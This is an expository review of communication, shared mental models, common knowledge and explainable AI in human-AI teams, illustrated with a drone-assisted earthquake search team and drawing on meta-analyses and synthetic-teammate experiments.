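# Communication, Shared Knowledge and Explainable AI in Human-AI Teams

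## Human-AI teams and the kinds of knowledge they can share

A human-AI team consists of at least one person and at least one AI system that work interdependently toward a common goal, with the AI system making some decisions of its own. Many examples come from military aviation and disaster response. Team members need compatible knowledge about the task, the situation around them and each other. Psychologists who study human teams regard communication as the main way to gain this knowledge. In computer science, much of the work on how AI systems should communicate with people is called explainable AI, which is research on methods that let people understand why an AI system produces its outputs or actions. Researchers on these topics come from psychology, robotics, human factors and several other fields, and they often use different words for the same thing or the same word for different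 things, with "shared" causing the most confusion.

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee report on AI in military operations, distinguishes teammates from tools. An infantry soldier may depend heavily on a gun, a helmet and a map, but the committee does not count these as team members because the dependence runs only one way. People who report separately to an officer and receive separate orders are not a team either. A teammate also needs some autonomy, which is relative, so one has to specify from whom and to do what. A person who may act only on an order has little autonomy, while space hardware that puts itself into safe mode when it detects a fault has a good deal for that one function.

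*Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) uses an example from aviation to distinguish automation from autonomy. Pilots hand the controls to an autopilot every day, but most would balk at flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of a trusted wingman. The autopilot performs a rigid function that the pilot can easily check, whereas a wingman has to respond to situations that nobody specified beforehand, and the pilot has to give up some control. The paper also concedes that, because machines are deterministic, the distinction depends partly on the observer.

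The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the word "team" because he thinks it misleads users about what they are getting. He prefers terms like "supertools" that keep the person visibly in charge. The National Academies committee answers that armed forces have long worked with animals, and that calling something a teammate does not give it equal authority or responsibility. Shneiderman is probably right about the expectations the word creates, but the problem of shared knowledge arises whenever two parties' decisions depend on each other, whatever the parties are called.

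Suppose Ines and Paul are looking for survivors in an apartment block after an earthquake. Ines climbs through the building while Paul stays on the ground floor with a radio and a map. A drone flies ahead, maps the rooms, chooses its own route and returns when its battery runs low. Ines and the drone need each other because the drone cannot open doors and Ines cannot look into rooms whose floors have collapsed. In a real case, the response to the 2021 condominium collapse in Surfside, Florida, combined soldiers, police, search dogs and uninhabited aircraft. The roboticist Robin Murphy concluded from it that a dog or a drone can be an important part of a search team without searching the way a person does.

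### Mental models and situation awareness

A mental model is what a person uses to describe, explain and predict a system, a task or a teammate. It is always a simplification, and people can manage with quite bad ones. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (Andrews et al., 2022) cites Donald Norman's example of people who clear a calculator many more times than they need to. Ines's model of the drone includes its return home on a low battery, but not the voltage that triggers the return, which she doesn't need to know.

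Mica Endsley defines situation awareness as knowing what is happening now, what it means and what is likely to happen next. She calls these three levels perception, comprehension and projection. Ines sees dust falling, takes it to mean that the slab above her is loose, and expects it to come down. Andrews and colleagues distinguish situation awareness from a mental model by how long each lasts. A mental model stays in long-term memory, and a person can run it, like a simulation, on many different cases. Situation awareness results from applying the model to the case at hand. Ines's mental model includes the fact that the drone turns back when its battery is low, while her situation awareness includes knowing that it has been up for eighteen minutes and is about to leave her in the dark.

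A team has a shared mental model when its members' models of the task and of the team are compatible. Converse, Cannon-Bowers and Salas, the psychologists who proposed the idea in 1993, thought each member might have as many as four models. In the search team, Ines would have a model of the task (search from the bottom up, mark each cleared room), of the equipment (the heat camera is useless through concrete), of the other members (Paul is cautious, the drone tends to mistake mattresses for people) and of how they interact (who reports what to whom, and how often). Later work often reduces these to two, task and team.

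An explanation from the drone, for instance that it left a room because the floor sagged, can help Ines improve her model of it. Such explanations connect explainable AI to the older research on teams.

### Four senses of "shared"

Suppose the drone puts a red mark on the east stairwell in a map that everyone can open. The information is now shared only in the weakest sense, that each member can access it. Paul may not have looked. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) worked out what it means for a network of computers to know something. They point out that if several processors share one memory, and their knowledge consists simply of its contents, then whatever one of them knows they all know, and they all know that they do. A common map doesn't put a search team in this position, because Ines's knowledge is not the contents of her tablet.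 Researchers have also confused access with knowledge. In a 1999 experiment described by Andrews and colleagues, they treated the presence of shared displays as a shared task model and never measured whether the participants had one.

A team's combined information can also imply facts that no member knows. Suppose the drone has recorded that a flight of the east stairs is gone, and Paul has heard from a neighbor that the family in 3B can only get out by those stairs. Together, these reports imply that the family can't get out, but no member of the team knows it. Halpern and Moses call this distributed knowledge.

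A stronger sense of "shared" is that every member actually holds the knowledge. Paul knows that the stairwell is blocked, Ines knows it, and the drone knows it. (To say that the drone "knows" something means only that it represents the fact and acts on it.)

Team members can also share knowledge of who knows what. This lets them divide up what they need to remember and ask one another for the rest, an arrangement psychologists call transactive memory. Paul does not need to know which gas valves are shut if he knows that Ines does and can ask her. In a busy team, this often substitutes for everyone knowing the same facts.

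Common knowledge is the strongest of the four. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each arrive in class already knowing that the instructor will be late, but who may each think that no one else knows. When one student says it aloud, they all learn that everyone knows.

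The notation is short. Let p be some fact, such as "the east stairwell is blocked".

- E p: every member knows p.
- EE p: every member knows that every member knows p.
- C p = E p and EE p and EEE p, and so on without end.

E p is not enough for some practical purposes, as the following example shows. Ines and the drone have agreed to meet on the third floor at the top of the east stairs or, if those are blocked, at the top of the west stairs. Ines reaches the foot of the east stairs and finds them full of rubble. The drone enters through a third-floor window, films the same rubble from above and adds it to its map. The radio is out, so they can't tell each other what they saw, but both now know p.

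Ines should go to the west landing only if the drone will be there, and she has no reason to think it has looked down the stairwell. For all she knows, it is hovering at the east landing as planned, so she climbs the west stairs and sets off along a cracked corridor toward the east side. The drone has no record of Ines seeing the rubble. Its software predicts that she is still heading for the east stairs, so it flies down outside the building to warn her, and they miss each other. Both knew p, so E p was true, but neither knew that the other knew it, so EE p was false.

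One more level of knowledge is not enough for them to coordinate. If the drone's camera caught Ines staring at the rubble, the drone knows that she knows about it and goes to the west landing. But Ines never noticed the camera, so she walks east as before.

The levels can matter even when a message tells nobody anything new about the world. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with an old puzzle about two children, Alice and Bob, who both have mud on their foreheads and can see only each other's. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both can already see, and then repeatedly asks whether either can prove that they are muddy. The first time, both say no. Alice then reasons that she must be muddy, because if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and said yes at once. Bob reasons the same way, and at the second question both say yes. Without the announcement they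 would keep saying no forever, because Alice could never rule out that Bob saw a clean face. Telling each child privately would not have helped. The same difference exists for the search team between an open radio call, which all members know the others heard, and three separate messages with the same words.

### Why no number of messages is enough

Talking will not give Ines and the drone common knowledge if their messages might get lost. This follows from the coordinated attack problem, which Halpern and Moses take from the computer scientist Jim Gray.

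Two generals are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. If they attack together they win, but if only one attacks he loses. Neither has a plan to attack yet, and neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may catch the messenger. General A sends "attack at dawn". It arrives, but A doesn't know this, so he won't attack yet. B sends back an acknowledgement. It arrives too, but B doesn't know that, and he knows that A won't attack without it. So A must acknowledge the acknowledgement. Every message that gets through adds one level of "he knows that I know", but its sender doesn't know whether it arrived.

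The proof that this never ends is by induction on the number of delivered messages. Zero messages do not suffice, because B has not heard of the attack. Now suppose that k messages do not suffice but k + 1 do. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals only attack together, the receiver must also attack whether or not it arrived. Then k messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption.

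Halpern and Moses prove that whenever the generals attack under a correct plan, it is common knowledge between them that they are attacking. They also prove that where delivery is not guaranteed, messages cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become so without them. Radio calls in a concrete stairwell therefore cannot make it common knowledge that the stairs are blocked, however many get through, although a clock that everyone can see can make it common knowledge that it is five o'clock.

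A perfectly reliable radio may not fix this. Suppose every message arrives either at once or after exactly one second, and the sender can't tell which. The sender must wait a second before being sure that the receiver knows. The receiver can't tell when the message left, so it must also wait a second before being sure that the sender knows this. Each further level of "the sender knows that the receiver knows" takes another second, so the team never reaches all the levels that common knowledge requires. An exact delivery time would solve the problem. So would a shared clock and a time stamp on the message, as long as the message is still guaranteed to arrive within a second. Halpern's *A computer scientist looks at game theory* restates the theorem that if the delay has no upper limit, the arrival of a message can never become common knowledge.

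The result is correct, but it applies only to guaranteed simultaneous action. Halpern and Moses note that real generals could accept a weaker guarantee, and that under suitable assumptions about the messenger, they can follow a plan in which, if one attacks, the other very probably will too. They also observe that, by the strict definition, even people in the same room never gain common knowledge of anything new, because there is always some doubt about exactly when each person took it in. Since people do coordinate, they must either rely on something weaker than common knowledge or reach it in some way other than counting messages.

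### Copresence and common ground

The psychologists Herbert Clark and Catherine Marshall had described the infinite list earlier, in ordinary conversation. In *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (1981), they imagine Ann asking Bob whether he has seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight. Ann must know which movie that is, and she must also know that Bob knows, or he will think of the wrong one. In one version, both have read a morning paper that misprinted the title. Bob has circled the correction in the late edition, and Ann has seen his circle, but he doesn't know that she has. Both now know the right movie, but the question still fails because Bob will assume she means the misprinted one. Clark and Marshall show how to construct a similar misunderstanding for each further level of knowledge about what the other person knows. If Ann had to check every level, and each check took a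 moment, she could never finish her question, yet people ask such questions in seconds.

Clark and Marshall reply that people infer the whole list from a single piece of evidence instead of checking it. The two main kinds of evidence are community membership and copresence. Licensed drivers, for example, can assume that other licensed drivers know what a red light means. Copresence means that the parties are together with each other and with the thing they know about. If Ines and Paul stand side by side in front of the rubble, and each sees the other looking at it, neither needs to reason about levels.

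This is an answer to the regress in conversation. It came nine years before the paper by Halpern and Moses and does not contradict their theorem. An inference from copresence can be wrong, since Paul may have been looking at his boots, but it gives people a good reason to act as if the fact were common knowledge.

Inferring what a teammate knows from what they can see also works less well with a drone. When Ines sees Paul face the rubble, she can assume he sees roughly what she sees. When she sees the drone's camera face the rubble, she can't tell whether its software has classified the stairs as impassable or as a cluttered floor. The National Academies committee expects many such mismatches, because people and AI systems take in information through different sensors and interpret it with different models. Community membership is also less useful for inferring what a drone knows, because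 Ines has little experience of what drones in general can be assumed to know.

For most purposes, the practical standard is common ground, which is what partners in a conversation take to be shared between them, sufficient for their present purpose. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science stresses that common ground belongs to a set of people and not to any one of them. Two people who each happen to believe they are meeting at noon do not yet have it. *Grounding in communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) compares it to what two pianists need for a duet. They must have the same piece in mind and keep adjusting to each other's timing, so they have to update their common ground from moment to moment. Partners in a conversation do this by grounding, which means exchanging evidence that they have understood what was said.

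The phrase "sufficient for their present purpose" makes the standard usable. If missing the drone means a two-minute walk for Ines, one acknowledgement is enough. If Paul is about to start a winch while she stands under the load, she will want to hear him repeat her position.

According to the National Academies, some researchers have found common ground, too, hard to apply and lacking in measures. The committee prefers the concept of shared situation awareness, for which tests exist. In the best-known test, also Endsley's, researchers stop a simulation without warning and ask the participants what is happening in it.

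### Compatible, identical and correct

Ines, Paul and the drone need models that lead them to expect the same things where their work meets, but they don't need to know all the same things. If Ines knows how to splint a leg, Paul and the drone don't need to. The team would lose the benefit of dividing the work if every member tried to know everything. Endsley distinguishes team situation awareness, the degree to which each member has the awareness that their own job requires, from shared situation awareness, which covers only the requirements that members have in common.

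Some knowledge of teammates' jobs seems to help. Andrews and colleagues cite work by Nancy Cooke, a psychologist who developed many of the measures in this area, in which teams performed better as their members learned more about one another's roles.

Teammates can agree and still be wrong. Suppose the drone's map and Ines's memory both come from the same building plans, which show a second exit that a contractor bricked up years ago. The drone and Ines would agree about the exit, and both would head for one that no longer exists. On Halpern and Moses's definitions, they share a belief rather than knowledge, since only true things can be known. Agreement alone is enough for some questions, such as which side each person should take when two people pass in a corridor, because any compatible choice works. It isn't enough for judging how much load a floor will bear, because that doesn't depend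 on what the team agrees.

Researchers measure the similarity and accuracy of team members' mental models separately. To measure similarity, they can ask each member to rate how closely pairs of concepts are related, such as "battery" and "search order". A program such as Pathfinder turns each member's ratings into a network, which the researcher compares with a teammate's. Members can also draw concept maps, which are scored by the share of links that two maps have in common. A third method is to ask both members the same questions and count the matching answers. These questions can ask members to predict a teammate's behavior, such as what the drone will do if it loses the signal. Andrews and colleagues report that most authors prefer to measure the expectations a model produces rather than its structure, because the expectations are supposed to improve coordination. To measure accuracy,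 the researcher compares the answers with the correct ones or with an expert's. Some tests cover only a member's own role, or only the roles of the others.

All of these methods capture only what the researcher thought to ask, and asking a question can change its answer. For example, being asked how far to trust the drone may make Ines trust it less.

In human teams, the scores correlate with performance. The review cites a field study of 71 military combat teams in which the similarity of members' mental models of the task and of teamwork predicted how well the team did. Model accuracy was also associated with effectiveness in several studies, though at least one found only a marginal effect. Andrews and colleagues take such findings as repeated proof that similarity improves performance, which is a bit strong because the results they describe are largely correlations. A team that has trained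 together for longer may well have both more similar models and better results.

### Whether a machine has a model to compare

One objection to applying this to Ines and the drone is that a mental model is something a person has. A drone has code, a map and perhaps a neural network, so there may be nothing in the drone to compare with her mental model. There are also practical objections, since a drone can't be interviewed or fill in a rating scale, and many AI systems built for one task contain nothing about the people who use them.

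The usual reply is operational: it asks what a machine represents and acts on, rather than what it has in mind. Halpern and Moses had to take this approach for computers. On their main definition, a processor knows a fact if the fact holds in every possible situation in which the processor would have exactly the same view, where the view is some function of the messages and events it has recorded. The processor can therefore know a fact without being aware of it or working anything out. They also mention a narrower definition, by which a processor knows only what appears explicitly in a designated part of its memory. The two definitions can give different answers in the stairwell. If the drone has clear pictures of the rubble but its software has never labeled them, it may know by the main definition that the stairs are blocked, but it will still plan a route up them. The narrower definition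 is more useful for a teammate because it is closer to what the drone will do.

Whether a person and a machine share a model can be judged by their expectations. In 2010 Jonker and colleagues proposed a definition that applies equally to people and machines, under which two models are shared to the extent that they produce the same answers to the same questions about the task and the team. For example, one can ask both Ines and the drone's planner which stairs Ines will take, then compare the answers. Andrews and colleagues think that direct questions of this kind are the most practical measure for both people and machines. They add that where designers have fixed the drone's behavior, there is a correct set of expectations about it, so the test should be whether Ines has those expectations, not merely whether she and the drone agree. How to test this is part of the wider problem of what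 counts as understanding a system.

The operational reply is good enough for research, but it requires comparing the human's model with the AI's, and few researchers have done that. Some robotics researchers describe a shared mental model as something they install in a robot. But a file about Ines in the drone's memory is a model of Ines, and whether she and the drone share anything depends on her own mental model. Gervits and colleagues (2020) claimed the first empirical support for the benefits of shared mental models in human-robot teams, but the sharing they studied was between robots, and they did not elicit the human's model. Hanna and Richards (2018) studied people working with virtual characters and found that better shared models were associated with more trust, but they measured the models by asking the people how well they felt the two sides understood each other. By their 2022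 review, Andrews and colleagues had found no study that collected measurements from both the human and the AI members of a team.

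## Why communication is held to be central to teamwork

If team researchers are right that communication is the main source of a team's shared knowledge, an AI system that communicates badly will be a poor teammate however good it is at its own job. Put in full, the argument has four steps:

1. When people's work is interdependent, each of them has to predict what the others will do and what they will need.
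2. Shared knowledge of the task, the situation and the team makes these predictions accurate.
3. Communication builds the shared knowledge and keeps it up to date.
4. All of this remains true when one of the partners is an AI system.

Suppose the drone has two minutes of battery left. Ines should not start down a dark corridor that only the drone's lamp can light. She will avoid the mistake if she knows about the battery. The drone could tell her, but she might also know because she has flown with it for a week or can see a warning light on its frame. The argument therefore depends on showing that these other sources are usually not enough.

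### Inputs, processes and outputs

The argument fits into a standard account of teams, the input-process-output model. As Lyons and colleagues describe it, inputs are what a team starts with, such as skills, resources and constraints. Processes are what the members do to combine these, including coordination, cooperation and communication. Outputs are the results the organization wanted. The search team's inputs include Ines's climbing experience, the drone's battery and the building plans, and its output is the number of people it brings out alive. If two teams with the same inputs get different results, researchers using this model would look for the cause in the teams' processes.

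Shared knowledge doesn't fit neatly into this model, since it is neither something the team started with nor something it does. Later versions therefore replace "process" with "mediator", a wider term that also covers states of the team. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, call these "emergent states" and include cohesion and shared knowledge among them. They expect talking to produce shared knowledge, which then changes how people talk. For example, once Ines learns that the drone mistakes mattresses for people, she will ask a follow-up question whenever it reports someone lying in a bedroom.

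*Human-AI teams* (Hagemann, Rieth et al., 2023) turns the model into a cycle for teams of people and machines. Each member works out what is happening and tells the others what they need to know, and together they form a common understanding. They then decide and act, which changes the situation, and the cycle starts again. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu et al., 2025), a review of 133 empirical studies, criticizes such frameworks for treating a team as a fixed arrangement of parts, although roles and habits change as members work together. The criticism is fair, but the four steps could still apply at every stage as a team changes.

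### Communication as the team's thinking

Nancy Cooke disagrees with the argument more fundamentally. In *Interactive Team Cognition* (2013), she and three colleagues argue that a team's cognition is an activity, which researchers should study in context and at the level of the whole team. The usual view is that Ines and the drone exchange messages to acquire knowledge, which then lets them coordinate. In Cooke's view, the exchange is itself the team's thinking, so researchers will miss it if they only add up what each member knows.

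The two views lead to different tests. A researcher who looks for knowledge in people's heads can use Endsley's method of interrupting the exercise to ask them questions. A researcher who follows Cooke might cut the radio link between Ines and Paul and record who notices, who tells whom, and whether they find another route for their messages, perhaps through the drone. A team can pass one test and fail the other. Ines and Paul might both know that a wall is moving, but each assume the other has warned the drone. Or the team might work around the broken link even though no member could have described the whole problem.

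If communication simply is the team's cognition, it is central by definition, and no experiment could count for or against the claim that it builds shared knowledge. The interactive view also has trouble explaining the earlier case in which Ines had to choose a landing while the radio was out. With no messages passing, her choice depended on what she believed about the drone. Cooke could answer that earlier interaction had shaped those beliefs, which is true but makes individual knowledge part of the explanation again. The view is more persuasive as advice about measurement, because the timing and direction of messages reveal failures that a questionnaire can't detect.

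### What studies of human teams found

Three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, are relevant to this argument. They report a correlation, ρ, corrected for unreliable measurement. A ρ of 0 means no linear relation and a ρ of 1 means a perfect one. Squaring ρ gives the share of the variation in one measure that is associated with variation in the other, so a ρ of .40 corresponds to 16 percent.

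In *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch (2009) pooled 72 studies with 4,795 groups. They distinguished openness, meaning how much and how broadly a team talks about its work, from the sharing of unique information, which only one member had at first. Much of the research on unique information uses a laboratory task called a hidden profile. Suppose the search team must choose between two ramps into the basement. Everyone knows that the west ramp is wide and close. Only Ines has smelled gas there, only Paul has heard that the wall above it is leaning, and only the drone has seen water at the bottom. Each of them has two reasons for the west ramp and one against, so each prefers it. They will find out that it is the worse choice only if they share what they know.

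Teams are bad at sharing what only one member knows. In hidden-profile tasks, they spent much more of their discussion on facts that everyone already had than on facts that only one member had (ρ = .69). They also shared more when their members were similar, and when a larger proportion of them could have found the right answer alone, so teams tended to share less when they had more to gain from it. None of this research concerned machines, but it is discouraging for human-AI teams, because a drone is sent to see what Ines can't.

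DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus's 2010 follow-up pooled 65 studies of team cognition, which covers shared mental models and transactive memory (knowing who knows what). *Does team communication represent a one-size-fits-all approach?* (Marlow, Lacerenza and colleagues, 2018) is the largest of the three meta-analyses, with 150 studies and 9,702 teams. It compared the quality of communication, such as how clear and useful it was, with its frequency.

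| Meta-analysis | Measure set against team performance | Correlations pooled | ρ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch | Information sharing, all kinds | 43 | .42 |
| | Sharing of unique information | 25 | .50 |
| | Openness | 19 | .32 |
| DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus | Team cognition, all kinds | 60 | .38 |
| | Transactive memory | 26 | .44 |
| | Similar or accurate mental models | 33 | .32 |
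| Marlow and colleagues | Communication, all kinds | 150 | .31 |
| | Quality | 78 | .36 |
| | Frequency | 51 | .19 |

The evidence supports the claim that shared knowledge helps teams. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus also tested whether team cognition predicts performance beyond what a team's cohesion and behavior predict. Cohesion and behavior, such as how well the team planned and coordinated, together accounted for 11.6 percent of the differences in performance. Adding team cognition raised this to 18.4 percent. The stronger result for transactive memory suggests that Ines may benefit more from learning what the drone can and can't detect than from receiving a copy of its whole map.

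The case for communication being central depends on communication producing this knowledge, and there is much less evidence for that step than for the steps around it. The 2009 meta-analysis found only nine correlations between information sharing and how well a team integrated its members' knowledge. The average was .34, but the estimated range across situations was .01 to .67. The 2010 paper relates team cognition to teamwork behavior in general (ρ = .43), which includes much besides communication, and the correlation doesn't show which came first.

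These studies do not show that communication matters more in more interdependent teams, although the argument would lead one to expect it. Marlow and colleagues predicted this effect but found no significant difference, and the figure was lower for highly interdependent tasks (.27) than for less interdependent ones (.39). They warn against reading much into this, since only 10 studies fell into the less interdependent group and even those teams had some interdependence. In the 2010 data, similar or accurate mental models predicted performance less well under high interdependence (.28) than under moderate interdependence (.38). Because almost all the teams studied were interdependent, this research provides little evidence about the effect of interdependence.

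The effects are also smaller when researchers measure performance objectively. For information sharing, ρ falls from .42 overall to .21, which explains about 4 percent of the differences in performance. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch think that raters' biases inflate the subjective measures, and that objective results such as profit depend on many things a team can't control. Both explanations are plausible. As an example of the second, the number of survivors Ines finds depends heavily on how many people were at home.

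A related worry is that "good communication" in these studies sometimes comes close to meaning "good teamwork". In Marlow and colleagues' data, the measure with the highest correlation was "information elaboration" (ρ = .52), which covers whether members explained and used what they shared. One questionnaire of this kind includes an item on whether members tried to use all the available information, and people who have just done well are likely to say yes. Counts of messages, which are harder to distort in this way, had a correlation of only .15. However, ratings of communication by team members and by outside observers had similar correlations (.32 and .29), so flattering self-reports can't be the whole explanation.

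Communication correlated with performance in teams that met face to face (ρ = .32) but hardly at all in teams that worked only through electronic tools (ρ = .10, from 14 studies). *A meta-analytic investigation of virtuality and information sharing in teams* (2011), by Mesmer-Magnus, DeChurch and three colleagues, pooled 94 studies and found that working at a distance improved the sharing of unique information but made teams less open. Openness mattered more to the performance of such teams. Ines and the drone resemble a virtual team even when they are in the same room, because the drone can't nod or look puzzled. The face-to-face results may therefore be too optimistic for Ines and the drone.

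### A synthetic pilot

The synthetic teammate project, which ran from 2011 to 2016, is the best-known attempt to put an AI system into a team and observe how the team communicates. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) is its final report. The researchers used a simulator in which three people fly a remotely piloted aircraft and photograph targets on the ground. According to *How Packaging of Information in Conversation Is Impacted by Communication Medium*, which describes the same simulator, a navigator, a pilot and a photographer each learn their own job, then fly 40-minute missions and try to take as many photographs as they can.

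The navigator, pilot and photographer have to exchange information to do the task. The navigator knows the route and the restrictions at each target, such as a maximum height. The pilot controls height and speed. The photographer needs a particular height and speed to get a sharp picture. For each target, the navigator has to give the pilot the restrictions, the pilot and the photographer have to agree on settings, and the photographer has to tell the pilot when the picture is good so that the pilot can fly on. The team loses photographs when messages come late, even if the messages are correct.

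McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018), in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, compared three kinds of team, with ten teams of each. In the first, the pilot was a computer program that exchanged text messages with two human teammates. In the second, the pilot was a person new to the task, and in the third, an experimenter who knew it well. The teams with the synthetic pilot did as well over whole missions as the teams of three novices but dealt with individual targets less efficiently. The teams with the experienced pilot did best.

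The program did about as well as a human beginner, which was impressive for its time. But with only ten teams of each kind, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in mission scores. The success of the experienced pilots also does not show how much communication contributed, because they knew more about the whole task as well as about when to speak.

Researchers distinguish pushing information, which means offering it before anyone asks, from pulling it, which means asking for it. The drone pushes if it reports a blocked door as soon as it finds one, while Ines pulls if she has to ask whether the door is open. Lyons and colleagues cite several studies of human teams in which the better teams asked fewer questions and still got the information they needed, because their members volunteered it. When Demir, McNeese and Cooke analyzed the synthetic teammate experiments in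 2017, they found that teams with the synthetic pilot pushed less than human teams, and that teams that pushed more had better awareness of the situation.

A synthetic pilot can ask for the height limit because it needs the limit to keep flying. To volunteer information, it has to work out what the photographer will need next, which is a different problem from flying. The difference is clearest when something goes wrong. In later experiments on the same task, the researchers added "roadblocks". Lematta, for example, studied teams over ten missions in which either the automation or the synthetic pilot sometimes failed. According to *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review that covers this work, human-autonomy teams scored significantly lower than human teams on coordinated awareness of the situation. The review attributes this to the agents' failure to anticipate and coordinate,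 especially during unexpected events.

The weakness may be specific to those programs rather than common to AI partners in general. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* (Cui and Yasseri, 2024) cites research in which mixed teams had better situation awareness and higher scores than all-human ones. The synthetic pilot could also handle only a narrow range of messages, whereas current language models can understand almost anything a teammate is likely to type, although being able to understand messages doesn't ensure that they send them at the right time.

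Two experiments from 2025 used language models to test whether an assistant should offer help unasked or wait for a question. In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu and colleagues gave 18 programmers three versions of an AI assistant. One answered only when asked, another watched the programmer's work and offered help by itself, and the third did the same but also showed where in the code it was working and on what. The programmers worked more efficiently when the assistant took the initiative, but it also interrupted them. Showing its activity reduced the disruption. In *Need Help?*, Chen and colleagues ran a randomized experiment with a programming assistant that volunteered suggestions and also found significant benefits, which depended on details of the design. Both results favor offering help over waiting for a question. However, a programmer with an assistant is a much simpler team than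 a search party, and an unwelcome suggestion in a code editor does little harm.

The evidence on AI partners also comes from a narrow range of settings. *Human-Agent Team Dynamics*, a review of 101 articles published between 2004 and 2021, found that over half of the empirical studies involved military and defense work. It is reasonable to conclude that communication matters with AI partners as it does with human ones, but researchers have tested this mainly in simulated aircraft and similar tasks.

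### Coordinating with fewer words

People who have watched expert teams object that these teams often hardly talk. The idea of shared mental models came partly from this observation. Cannon-Bowers and Salas, quoted by DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, remarked that expert teams "can often coordinate their behavior without the need to communicate". Psychologists call this implicit coordination, in which team members act on what they expect each other to do without agreeing on it first. In an example from Hagemann and colleagues, a robot detects that a person has reached a certain point in an experiment and gets out the materials for the next step.

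An expert team's silence is compatible with the argument if its members talked a great deal while they were becoming expert. Consistent with this, Marlow and colleagues found that communication was more closely related to performance in teams whose members had worked together longer. If practice made communication unnecessary, the relationship should be weaker in those teams. They suggest that members of familiar teams learn who knows what, so they need fewer messages and each one helps more. That would also explain why the quality of communication predicts performance better than its frequency. But this is only an interpretation, because the studies they pooled did not follow the same teams as they became familiar.

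Implicit coordination is harder with a machine. Stowers, Brady and colleagues (2021) point out in *Improving Teamwork Competencies in Human-Machine Teams* that it depends on contextual cues that machines are poor at detecting. Paul can tell from Ines's breathing on the radio that she is carrying someone. The drone would need software to do this, and if nobody had thought to write or train it, Ines would have to tell the drone in words.

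Messages also take time and attention. While Ines is listening to the drone, she may miss a voice behind a wall. Stowers and colleagues call these demands "communication overhead" and count avoiding unnecessary messages as part of good coordination. Marlow and colleagues suggest information overload as one reason why communication frequency is so weakly related to performance. They couldn't test whether performance falls once a team talks too much, because the studies measured frequency in too many different ways.

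Closed-loop communication shows the trade-off. The sender says something, the receiver repeats it, and the sender confirms that the repetition is right. If Ines tells Paul to lower the winch by two meters, he says "down two meters" and she says "correct" before he touches the control. This catches mishearings but requires three transmissions instead of one. Psychologists recommend it for human teams in dangerous work. According to Hagemann and colleagues, nobody had investigated its effects in human-AI teams as of 2023. They think it might disrupt the work and perhaps suits only important or sensitive tasks. For example, a drone that waited for Ines to confirm every room it had mapped would keep interrupting her and delay the mapping.

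This counts against designs that assume more communication is better, such as a drone that narrates everything it does, but not against communication itself. The value of a message depends on whether it contains something the receiver lacks and can use. Hagemann and colleagues cite evidence that high-performing teams spend more time sharing information and less time deciding on a plan, so time spent communicating isn't necessarily wasted.

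### Learning about a partner without being told

Another objection is that partners can learn the same things in other ways, such as by training together, using a common display, or watching each other.

Training has good experimental support. In cross-training, a method from human teams, members temporarily swap jobs to learn what the others need. Nikolaidis and Shah adapted it for robots in *Human-Robot Cross-Training* (2013), with 36 participants. Normally the person placed screws and the robot drilled them, and the robot had to learn the order in which each person preferred to work. In the cross-training group, the person and the robot also practiced with their roles reversed, so that the person could demonstrate how the robot should act and see how the robot expected a person to behave. In the comparison group, the robot learned from the person's ratings of its actions as good or bad.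 When they later did the task together, the cross-trained pairs spent 71 percent more time working simultaneously, and the people spent 41 percent less time waiting.

These are large effects, and nobody had to put a preference into words. But the comparison group used a rather poor form of communication, since a robot can learn from a rating that it did something wrong, but not what would have been right. The experiment shows that a robot learns more from swapping roles than from ratings, but not that practice can replace conversation, because the robot and its partner couldn't converse. The task was also repetitive, and preferences stayed the same from round to round.

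Training also prepares a system only for the partners it trained with. Stowers and colleagues give the example of OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks that beat top human players at the video game Dota 2. The networks coordinated well with each other but did worse when playing alongside people. Later research traced this to their training, which had taught them only about partners like themselves. If Ines falls ill and a stranger takes her place, the drone's knowledge of her habits may make it work less well with the stranger.

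Shared displays avoid some interruptions, since Paul can look at the map when he has a moment. But as the red mark on the stairwell showed, putting something on a display doesn't mean anyone has seen it. Watching a partner has the same limits as copresence with a drone. Ines can see the drone turn around but can't tell whether it did so because of its battery, a closed door or a person it has detected.

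The argument that communication is the only source of shared knowledge is too strong if communication means signals that one partner produces to inform another. A team that repeats the same task with the same members can get much of what it needs from practice and observation. Some definitions of communication are broad enough to include displays, demonstrations and visible movements. But if everything that changes a partner's beliefs counts as communication, the claim that communication builds shared knowledge becomes trivial.

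### When a message is worth its cost

These objections affect some messages more than others, which a rough calculation makes clear. Let p be the probability that a partner lacks a piece of information and will make a mistake without it. Let L be the loss from the mistake and c the cost of the interruption. The message is worth sending if

p × L > c.

Suppose that Ines loses two minutes if she is caught out when the drone leaves without warning, and that listening to a warning takes five seconds. On their first day together, there may be an even chance that she will be caught out. The expected loss is then 60 seconds, so the drone should warn her. After a month of practice, the chance may be 1 in 100 and the expected loss about one second, so the drone should stay quiet. But if the drone detects a new crack in the floor of the room she is about to enter, it should warn her even after that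 month, because practice could not have prepared her for it. Without a warning, she would almost certainly be caught out and could die.

Practice lowers p for whatever stays the same, such as a partner's habits, the standard procedure and the usual meaning of a signal. It can't lower p for facts that are new, have just changed, or are visible to only one partner. Teams most need to communicate about these facts, which are common in the work people want AI teammates for. Hagemann and colleagues similarly argue that everyone can learn standard procedures in advance, but a team in a situation without a procedure must discuss goals and strategy intensively before it can start.

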